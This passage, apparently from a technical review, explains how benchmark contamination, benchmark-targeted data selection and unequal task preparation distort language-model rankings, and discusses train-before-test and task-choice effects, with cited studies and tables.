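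Comparing a model's scores on possibly contaminated items and new ones can miss contamination that raises both scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on near copies of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on that half, and by just as much on the other half. An evaluator who compared the two halves would have found no gap and might have concluded that the model was uncontaminated.

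They also recommend testing models on a different benchmark from the same field. In their experiment, accuracy on a second set of mystery stories stayed at about 28 percent, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. But guessing would give 24 percent on that set, so the stories may have been too hard to show any improvement. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), detection can show that there is a problem but can't rule one out.

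### Inserting test questions on purpose

Detection methods don't measure how much contamination raises a score. To measure that, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, added questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks to pretraining data. They repeated each group of questions a different number of times and left out 10,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

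| Parameters | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a test question in the pretraining data raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. Quadrupling the contamination-free training data would rarely raise an average score that much. The effect of a single copy is harder to measure because in preliminary runs it was often one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

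The effect shrinks when the model trains on more text. For the 124-million-parameter model, twelve copies of a question added 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter but had no detectable effect at 300. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter and then continued with new text. By 140 tokens per parameter, the model no longer had an advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model never completely forgot the questions.

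They found similar forgetting in a larger model. They took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, and inserted four benchmarks into its training data four times each. This raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

Forgetting is less complete when test questions keep turning up throughout training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread contaminated questions evenly over the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which also had 140 tokens per parameter. Four copies of a question raised the final score by about one point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19. The larger model may also have memorised more. A benchmark that a developer scraped a few times during a long pretraining run may therefore have little effect on scores, while one that appears on hundreds of websites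 could have a large effect. Contamination near the end of training, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's last training stage, is more worrying because little new text follows it.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to contaminate because the model only has to prefer one short answer. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, requires the model to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models solved almost no problems with ten copies or fewer, but scored near the maximum with about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2 percent of all training tokens, far more than is likely by accident.

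When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the scores fell to roughly zero. They conclude that the models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics from them. They are surely right about these models, but the models were too small to solve competition problems anyway. The MuSR result suggests that a larger model can learn something more general from contaminated data.

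Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of near copies at a realistic rate. From Olmo's data, they calculated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near copies of any given MBPP problem. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four near copies of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR problems than models fine-tuned without the copies. For Olmo, part of this gap came from the model without the copies getting worse during fine-tuning.

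These 10 or 11 points are not an estimate of how much published MuSR scores are inflated. The rate comes from textbook programming exercises, which are common online, and the researchers found no near copies of MuSR problems in the Olmo data that they searched. Fine-tuning on data ten times is also very different from pretraining on it once.

### Selecting a corpus to match the benchmarks

Developers can also make a corpus resemble a test without including any test items. In July 2025, researchers at Apple published a method for doing this, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). It has four steps:

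1. Take a sample of 10 million documents from a pool of web text, and use an embedding model to turn each document and each benchmark example into a list of numbers.
2. Score each sampled document by how similar it is to the benchmark examples.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the top-scoring 10 percent of the sample from the rest.
4. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the best 10 percent of the text, measured in tokens.

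For the scoring step, each benchmark example ranks all the sampled documents by similarity. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank that example $i$ gives document $j$, the document's score is

$$S_j = \max_i v(r_{ij})$$

where $v$ is a function that gives better ranks higher values. Only a document's best rank counts. A page that ranks third for one biology question and near the bottom for everything else beats a page that ranks 500th for every question. With more than 14,000 benchmark examples, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one of them to reach the top 10 percent.

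The researchers targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and trained more than 500 models to compare the resulting corpora with others. They express the gains as compute multipliers, where a multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches the same score with half the compute. BETR had a multiplier of 1.8 against DCLM-Baseline's filter on one pool of web text and 2.5 on another. Its multiplier against no filtering was 4.7.

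The researchers used only the benchmarks' training examples, which developers may legitimately use. When they targeted the test questions instead, the average score was 62.4 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for the training examples. Removing documents that shared word sequences with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points. The gain therefore doesn't depend on contamination, and searching the corpus for test questions would reveal no problem.

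But much of the gain doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. The next table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with each corpus selected from the same pool.

| Corpus | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The corpus that targets the ten standard benchmarks does best of the three on those benchmarks and worst on the others. Targeting a single benchmark has a more extreme effect. In shorter training runs, a corpus aimed at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU. A corpus aimed at MMLU scored 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the benchmark chosen.

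DCLM-Baseline isn't a neutral reference point either. The 39 other benchmarks come from the test suite that Li and colleagues built for DataComp-LM, and Li and colleagues chose DCLM-Baseline's filter partly by its results on that suite. DCLM-Baseline's good score on those benchmarks may therefore reflect the same kind of targeting, done by trial and error.

A developer can therefore tune a corpus to a test suite without including any test items, and this can raise scores more than a real improvement in method does. Canon layers, for example, had a multiplier of only about 1.4. On the ten standard benchmarks, a plain transformer trained on a BETR corpus would probably beat a transformer with Canon layers trained on DCLM-Baseline, and a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that Canon layers were harmful. The BETR corpus is still better for someone who wants a model for tasks like those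 ten.

### Biology and forecasting

Overlap is harder to rule out in fields where scientists reuse and repackage the same measurements. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) tested Geneformer, scGPT and UCE, three foundation models of gene activity. These models learn from measurements of millions of individual cells and turn each cell into a list of features. The test was to predict how strongly cells respond when scientists suppress a particular gene.

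Shoeibi and Yousefi took unusual care to keep training and test data apart. They fixed their rules before looking at the test results, made sure that no suppressed gene appeared in both the training and test data for their predictors, and used the test data only once. They call the two datasets "external" only in relation to the training of those predictors. The foundation models might have been pretrained on the same cells, and nobody can exclude this without a full list of their pretraining data. The datasets came out in 2022, before the May 2023 data collection used by the scGPT version in the study, so the dates don't rule out overlap either.

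Overlap between pretraining and test data affects some conclusions more than others. Geneformer, scGPT and UCE did not reliably beat a simpler predictor based directly on gene activity. On one dataset, Geneformer explained 79.4 percent of the variation in response and the simpler predictor explained 76.5 percent, while scGPT and UCE did worse than the simpler predictor. Overlap would most likely have helped the foundation models, so the finding that they did not reliably beat the simpler predictor is still fairly convincing. Geneformer's lead over scGPT and UCE is less convincing, because its pretraining corpus might have overlapped more with the test data than theirs did.

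One documented case of leakage involves time-series foundation models, which forecast quantities such as electricity demand or traffic. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced a forecasting benchmark, reports that the pretraining data of an existing model, Moirai, included some of the benchmark's test data. The paper compares the original Moirai with a version retrained on a corpus without the overlap. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the errors. On medium-range forecasts of traffic readings taken every five minutes in Seattle, the large version of the original model had an average error of 33 percent, compared with 85 percent for the retrained one. For the small versions, the errors were 75 and 77 percent, so the larger model seems to have memorised more. The two corpora also differed in other ways, so leakage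 may not explain the whole gap, and on a set of taxi data the original model's medium-range forecasts were slightly worse than the retrained model's.

Finding test data that no model has trained on is difficult in this field. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6 percent were absent from every model's training data. Matching datasets by name is unreliable, because the same electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in another.

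Leakage can improve a model's forecasts even when the model was never trained on the test series. Meyer and colleagues trained small models on seven stock indices, including Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei, along with unrelated data, and tested their forecasts of the American S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. Some models were trained on data from the other indices only up to December 2019, and others on data through 2020. Up to the start of May, the models trained on the 2020 data had an average error of about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the rest, and they were more accurate in eight of ten repetitions. After that, the two groups were equally accurate.

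A search for copied data would have missed this leak because the S&P 500 was not in the training data. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose testing forecasting models only on observations made after the latest date in any competing model's training data.

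## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Searching for copied test items can't reveal training on the test task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing, so that the less prepared ones can catch up. It compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

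### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU and GSM8K. They chose only models with a known number of training tokens, so they could estimate pretraining compute. They then split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, technical reports began to describe practices that could prepare a model for benchmarks. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose their data mixtures.

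To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K. Models do no better than guessing until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which accuracy then rises. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

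Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, which looks like rapid progress in training. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, with three passes over each set. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing before fine-tuning and then improved by more than ten points.

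The fine-tuning settings may have suited the older models better. In a test of this possibility on MMLU, each newer model used the best of five learning rates, while the older models kept the standard ones. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, still a negligible difference.

Splitting the models by language gave a similar result. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. After identical fine-tuning, the gaps were only about one point and not significant, so the original GSM8K gap doesn't show that Chinese text makes models better at maths problems written in English.

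The evidence that preparation explains the newer models' lead is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a separate causal analysis, the researchers estimated how much newer models had gained from anything other than preparation for the task. They found −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A real improvement of up to about 6 points on GSM8K, a third of the original lead, is therefore still possible.

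### Recreating the gap on purpose

If preparation explains the newer models' lead, preparing older models should produce a similar lead. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each older model for one pass over the task data and kept an unchanged copy as a control. The fine-tuned copies led the controls by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, as expected if only some of the newer models had been prepared for the tests. The researchers then fine-tuned both the controls and the already fine-tuned copies on the task data, and the leads fell to 0.6 points.

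This experiment shows that identical fine-tuning can remove an advantage known to come from preparation. It doesn't show that a different kind of advantage would survive. Testing that requires models known to be better for some other reason, and the best available example is models trained with more compute. After fine-tuning, their MMLU scores still rose steeply with compute, and the equation explained 98.9 percent of the variation, up from 94.3 percent before. So fine-tuning doesn't make all models equal, although it could still hide smaller differences between training recipes.

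### The same questions in two formats

Evaluators commonly use one of two methods to test a model on a question with four possible answers. In a cloze test, the evaluator gives the model only the question and checks which answer has the highest probability as a continuation. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the model has to pick a letter. If the question is "Which gas do plants absorb?", a model might give "carbon dioxide" a high probability as a continuation but fail to connect it with the letter C.

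ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, while MMLU uses multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three benchmarks in both formats. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
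| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the multiple-choice gaps before fine-tuning are large and statistically significant. The questions test the same facts in either format, so the newer models seem to lead on MMLU mostly because they are better at multiple choice, and hardly at all because they know more. Memorised test items probably don't explain the lead, because the newer models had no lead on ARC and HellaSwag until those benchmarks were rewritten as multiple choice.

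This result also matters for comparisons of training corpora. In the experiments by Nezhurina and colleagues, the corpora with the best MMLU results contained a lot of instruction-like text. Some of their advantage may be skill at multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, which a user could teach a model with a little fine-tuning.

There is no equivalent check for GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number. Training on 600,000 maths problems probably teaches a model some maths as well as the format, so the older models may have caught up partly by learning maths that the newer ones had already learned in pretraining. Whether that earlier learning was an unfair advantage depends on what one wants to compare. The paper acknowledges that "what's an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others."

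Fine-tuning narrows the newer models' lead less when the fine-tuning data don't match the test. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices, it reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four choices, so the models had little practice with answer letters beyond D. On a version of MMLU Pro cut to four choices, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the lead was no longer significant. On the hardest MATH problems, fine-tuning reduced the lead only from 1.6 points to 1.3, perhaps because those problems contain much more mathematical notation than the fine-tuning data.

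Fine-tuning first also makes small models more useful for comparisons. Without it, models needed about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs of pretraining to beat random guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed about $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, or roughly 1/23 as much. A developer who tests new corpora on small models could therefore get useful MMLU results from models that would otherwise score no better than chance.

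### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

The same adjustment changes how whole model families compare. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose three families that had probably received very different amounts of preparation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia on the Pile, which is unlikely to contain much text resembling the benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which may contain more. Alibaba deliberately included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining data.

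Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looks like the best family at every level of compute, and no Pythia model beats random guessing. After fine-tuning, all three families follow nearly the same curve, and scores rise steadily with compute. Pythia's larger models had learned more than its smaller ones, but the test didn't show this without fine-tuning.

Across all 56 models, the adjustment changed a model's MMLU rank by an average of 4.8 places, and one model moved 16 places. The researchers found similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, which had already had some preparation. The newer chat models' lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

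### Train-before-test

Zhang and colleagues turned this adjustment into a general protocol called train-before-test:

1. Choose a benchmark that has training examples as well as test questions.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same training examples, trying the same few learning rates for each.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
4. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

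This protocol measures what the researchers call model potential, the performance a model can reach after adaptation. They applied it to 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, which cover language understanding, common sense, general question answering, science, maths and medicine. They trained each model for five passes over up to 50,000 examples per benchmark. To save memory, they trained a small number of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

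Their main question was whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks rank four models as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
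| Benchmark 1 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Benchmark 2 | Y | W | X | Z |

Four models form six pairs. The benchmarks rank two pairs (W and Y, X and Y) in opposite orders and the other four in the same order, so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 \approx 0.33$. The value of $\tau$ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, or two thirds in this example.

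Train-before-test raised the average τ across all pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Two benchmarks typically disagreed on which model was better for about 24 percent of model pairs under direct evaluation and 12 percent under train-before-test. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so the number of disagreements fell from about 440 to 220.

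Agreement rose most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average τ with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. Benchmarks for the same skill had also disagreed surprisingly often. The τ between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, was only 0.55 and rose to 0.84. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised the overall average to 0.61.

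These figures cover only benchmarks on which fine-tuning works. Zhang and colleagues excluded five others because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve on them. They also excluded most benchmarks that require models to write out answers, because these take a lot of computing and are too hard for small models.

### Perplexity and a single factor

A model that predicts text better should also do better on downstream tasks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia pages, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025. All the models came out before then, so they couldn't have trained on these texts. The team left out the Gemma models because the testing software measured their perplexity unreliably.

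Under direct evaluation, the perplexity rankings agreed poorly with the benchmark rankings (average τ of 0.48). When the researchers fine-tuned the models before measuring both, the average rose to 0.74. They also compared perplexity before fine-tuning with benchmark scores afterwards. The average τ was 0.78 for base models, so a developer can learn a lot about a base model's potential without fine-tuning it. It was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, probably because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores but makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

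The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the scores of all 61 models on 24 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This single score per model accounted for 70 percent of the variation under direct evaluation and 86 percent under train-before-test. Among the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74 to 93 percent. After equal preparation, a model that is good at one of these tasks therefore tends to be good at the rest.

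That single number rises with pretraining compute. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang calls it an open question what exactly the number represents, since data quality, architecture and optimisation also play a role.

### Models of the same size

The link with compute limits what we can conclude from the high average agreement. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any sensible test should rank a 14-billion-parameter model above a 70-million one. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average τ within groups of similar models.

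| Models compared | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 6 to 7 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Agreement improves in every group, but it is still low for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A τ of 0.28 means two benchmarks put only 64 percent of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for random rankings. Someone choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models can't rely on a single benchmark, even after fine-tuning.

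Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement here, because grouping models by size removes the main difference between them. The two families in the table support this explanation. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens but differ greatly in size, and the benchmarks rank them in nearly the same order after fine-tuning. The Yi models have 6 or 9 billion parameters and similar pretraining compute, so there may be little real difference to detect. Still, people who compare training methods usually want to know how models with equal compute differ, and the protocol is least consistent on those differences.

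### Adaptability or prior learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune all the released models as a substitute for adding task-like text to their pretraining. König and colleagues call this a powerful strategy, but they think it threatens construct validity because it changes the research question from how pretraining affects capability to "how adaptable is the model to the test task".

Two models can get the same score after fine-tuning even if one learned much more in pretraining. For example, one model might learn to solve word problems from its pretraining corpus, while the other learns to solve them only from the fine-tuning data. Equal scores after fine-tuning therefore show that the fine-tuning data could make up for any difference between the corpora, not that the corpora were equally good.

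Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explicitly assume that fine-tuning has a similar effect to adding task data during pretraining, and offer some evidence for it. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model was older or newer from its compute and benchmark score. It was right 73.9 percent of the time on GSM8K and 64.6 percent on MMLU. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned versions, its accuracy fell to about 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. So fine-tuned older models resemble newer models in their scores on these two benchmarks, though they may differ in other ways.

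The perplexity result also helps answer the objection, because if fine-tuning alone had created the consistent rankings, we would not expect them to match an order measured before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rankings reflect something already present in the models. That seems right, but larger models have both lower perplexity and higher potential, so size alone could produce much of the correlation between them. A stronger test would check whether perplexity still predicts fine-tuned scores among models of the same size.

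The researchers also don't claim that potential should replace every other measure. They recommend direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to use, and train-before-test for judging how well it can adapt. Since they intend to measure adaptability, the objection mostly applies to people who use the results to judge pretraining.

### How much preparation is enough

Even when the ranking is meant to measure adaptability, it can depend on how much fine-tuning data the models receive. *No Second Run*, a paper from November 2026, fine-tunes different base models on increasing amounts of data and measures how many points each gains for every tenfold increase. It reports that a model with a lower initial score can overtake a higher-scoring one if it gains points faster.

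Suppose that after 1,000 examples model X scores 50 and model Y scores 46. For every tenfold increase in data, X gains 4 points and Y gains 6. At 100,000 examples both score 58, and with more data Y is ahead. An evaluator who stopped at 10,000 examples would rank X first.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore require the fine-tuning data to be sufficient as well as identical. Their causal analysis assumes that the benefit of preparation eventually levels off and that every model has reached that point. Older models caught up with newer ones, which suggests that the older ones had enough data. This is less certain across the 24 benchmarks in the later study, where training sets could be as small as 1,000 examples.

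The choice of fine-tuning data matters too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset was used. Because they tested only one model, this doesn't show that the choice of dataset would change the ranking of models, but it would if some models benefited more than others from a particular dataset.

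### Preparing models on the test questions

Many benchmarks have no suitable training data, so Wang and Heckel developed a version of train-before-test that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The first stage trains the model on the single labelled question and rewards correct answers, which teaches it the format. The second stage trains it on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model responds to each question 32 times, and the software rewards the responses that give the most common answer. This works when that answer is usually right.

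To check whether training on the test questions had inflated the scores, the researchers trained models on half of the 500 MATH problems and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, which suggests that the models hadn't merely adapted to particular questions.

The method made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much more consistent, raising their correlation from 0.58 to 0.91. This correlation isn't comparable with the Kendall's τ values above, which are a different measure. On GSM8K, the method also needed less computation than supervised fine-tuning. For a model with 600 million parameters, direct evaluation took 19 minutes, the new method about two hours, and supervised fine-tuning and testing more than ten hours.

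Wang and Heckel also tried it on a benchmark of hospital cases, for which a training set would need expensive labels from doctors. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters improved from 21.9 percent correct diagnoses, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3 percent. At least one model needed the first stage. Without it, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 percent of its responses, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement with the majority.

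Several groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, to improve its reasoning, and reported scores that averaged 27 points above the base model's. When Wang and Heckel prepared all the models with their method, the gap almost disappeared. They suggest that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

The objection about construct validity is especially serious here because many of the methods under comparison are forms of reinforcement learning on maths problems. Preparing the base model with reinforcement learning therefore gives it much of the treatment that the comparison is supposed to test. The result shows that a base model can reach similar scores with very little labelled data, which weakens the case for complicated training methods, but the original training may still have affected reasoning.

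The scores before preparation came from earlier publications, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. They limited responses to 3,072 tokens in their tests, which might hold back models that reason at length. Even after preparation, models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, still consistently scored higher than the base models.

Majority voting is a poor reward for tasks such as programming, where two correct programs can look completely different. For those tasks, evaluators would still need training examples or another way to check the responses.

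### Access, cost and model size

Every version of the protocol requires evaluators to train the models. They can do this with models whose parameters are public, but some commercial providers don't easily allow it. Zhang and colleagues reply that the providers are at fault, and that wider use of train-before-test would give companies a reason to make fine-tuning easier. They may be right, but this doesn't help someone who has to compare closed models today.

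Fine-tuning also takes far more computation than testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune their models and 400 to evaluate them. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could reduce the computation by using fewer benchmarks, because the rankings on one benchmark also hold on others. Using fewer benchmarks is reasonable only when the models differ greatly in size.

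The later study included no model above 14 billion parameters, and neither study included a model from after 2024, so we don't know whether the rankings would be as consistent for much larger models or for recent ones with long reinforcement-learning stages. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tries to estimate a base model's potential without fine-tuning it, using models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters. It measures how often a base model assigns a higher probability to the better of two responses, and compares the results with the scores of the instruction-tuned versions. If this kind of estimate proves reliable, evaluators could assess models that are too large for them to fine-tune.

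### Choosing a model, judging a method and measuring progress

Train-before-test is most useful to someone who wants to choose a released model and fine-tune it. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a user can't just pick the benchmark closest to their application, because even benchmarks for the same skill disagree under direct evaluation, and no benchmark matches an application exactly. If the models are similar in size, though, the safest approach is to fine-tune the shortlisted ones on the user's own data.

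The protocol is better at casting doubt on claims about training methods than at deciding which method is better. A lead that disappears after a little fine-tuning is poor evidence for a new architecture. But if Qwen 1.5 had stayed ahead of Llama 2 after fine-tuning, its lead could have come from its corpus, architecture or compute, because the protocol reduces only one confounder, unequal preparation for the task.

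Giving models the same preparation also helps measure how fast the field is moving. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the best scores at each level of compute among models from before November 2023 and compared them with the best among all models. Fine-tuning all the models the same way first made the apparent improvement about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K. Much of the apparent progress in base models over that period therefore came from training data better suited to the benchmarks.

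The newer models could still be better to use. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute because Meta trained the smaller model on many more tokens. A comparison at equal pretraining compute would show no progress here, but a model with about a ninth as many parameters takes much less compute to run and fine-tune.

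## How the choice of tasks and test procedure changes the ranking

Even after equal preparation, two similar-sized models often rank in opposite orders on different benchmarks. A ranking can therefore change with the choice of tasks, the method of combining scores, and the way each test is run.

### Two models on five tasks

Suppose two models, R and S, get these invented scores, in percent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean score | Mean rank |
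|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 71 | 64 | 82 | 55 | 44 | 63.2 | 1.4 |
| Model S | 69 | 62 | 80 | 56 | 52 | 63.8 | 1.6 |

S has the higher mean score over all five tasks. A developer who tested only on tasks 1 to 3 would find R two points ahead, while one who tested only on tasks 3 to 5 would find S more than two points ahead.

The order also changes if we keep all five tasks and average the models' ranks. R comes first on three tasks and second on two, so its mean rank is 1.4, which is better than 1.6 for S. S has the higher mean score because of its 8-point lead on task 5, but the mean rank counts that lead as one win. R has the higher mean score in four of the ten possible sets of three tasks and the better mean rank in seven.

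Neither method is right for every purpose. If 8 points on task 5 are a big practical difference, the mean rank hides it. If scores on task 5 just vary more than those on the other tasks, the mean score gives that task too much influence.

*geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 14 datasets that involve labelling each pixel of a satellite or aerial image. DEO Swin, which was pretrained on such images, has a mean score of 63.6, and SwinV2-B, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, has 63.2. But SwinV2-B has the better mean rank (9.6 versus 12.9) and scores higher on nine of the 14 datasets. DEO Swin's mean is higher only because of one flood-mapping dataset, where it leads by 10.7 points. Without that dataset, SwinV2-B's mean would be about 0.4 points higher than DEO Swin's.

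### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks that researchers have adopted as standard. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every subset of tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

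Dehghani and colleagues found that the best model can change with the choice of tasks. VTAB groups its 19 image tasks into ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and tests of scene structure. Among 32 models, a different one came first in each group. On Long Range Arena, which tests transformers designed for long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks that they list. Averaging favours models that do fairly well on every task, which may be the wrong choice for someone with only one task.

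The SuperGLUE result probably exaggerates how much the choice of tasks matters when comparing very different models. Many of the 55 models were transformers with small changes, such as a different activation function, so the leaders may have been nearly tied. But research papers often compare such variants, and a different set of tasks could easily reverse their conclusions.

Standard tasks can also favour a whole class of architectures. Most GLUE tasks ask how two pieces of text are related, which suits models that can process both together. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other equally reasonable tasks might have led researchers to develop different architectures. In fields without standard tasks, such as recommender systems, researchers have more freedom to pick tasks that suit their method, so rankings can reflect that choice as well as luck.

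Shortening a benchmark to save computation can also change the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares rankings from subsets of tasks with the full rankings. The rank correlation could fall to 0.54 when the subset was chosen at random, but it never fell below 0.87 when the subset contained tasks of medium difficulty.

### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark with an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task. Ordinal benchmarks often rank models by win rate. With $m$ models and $n$ tasks, the win rate of model $i$ is

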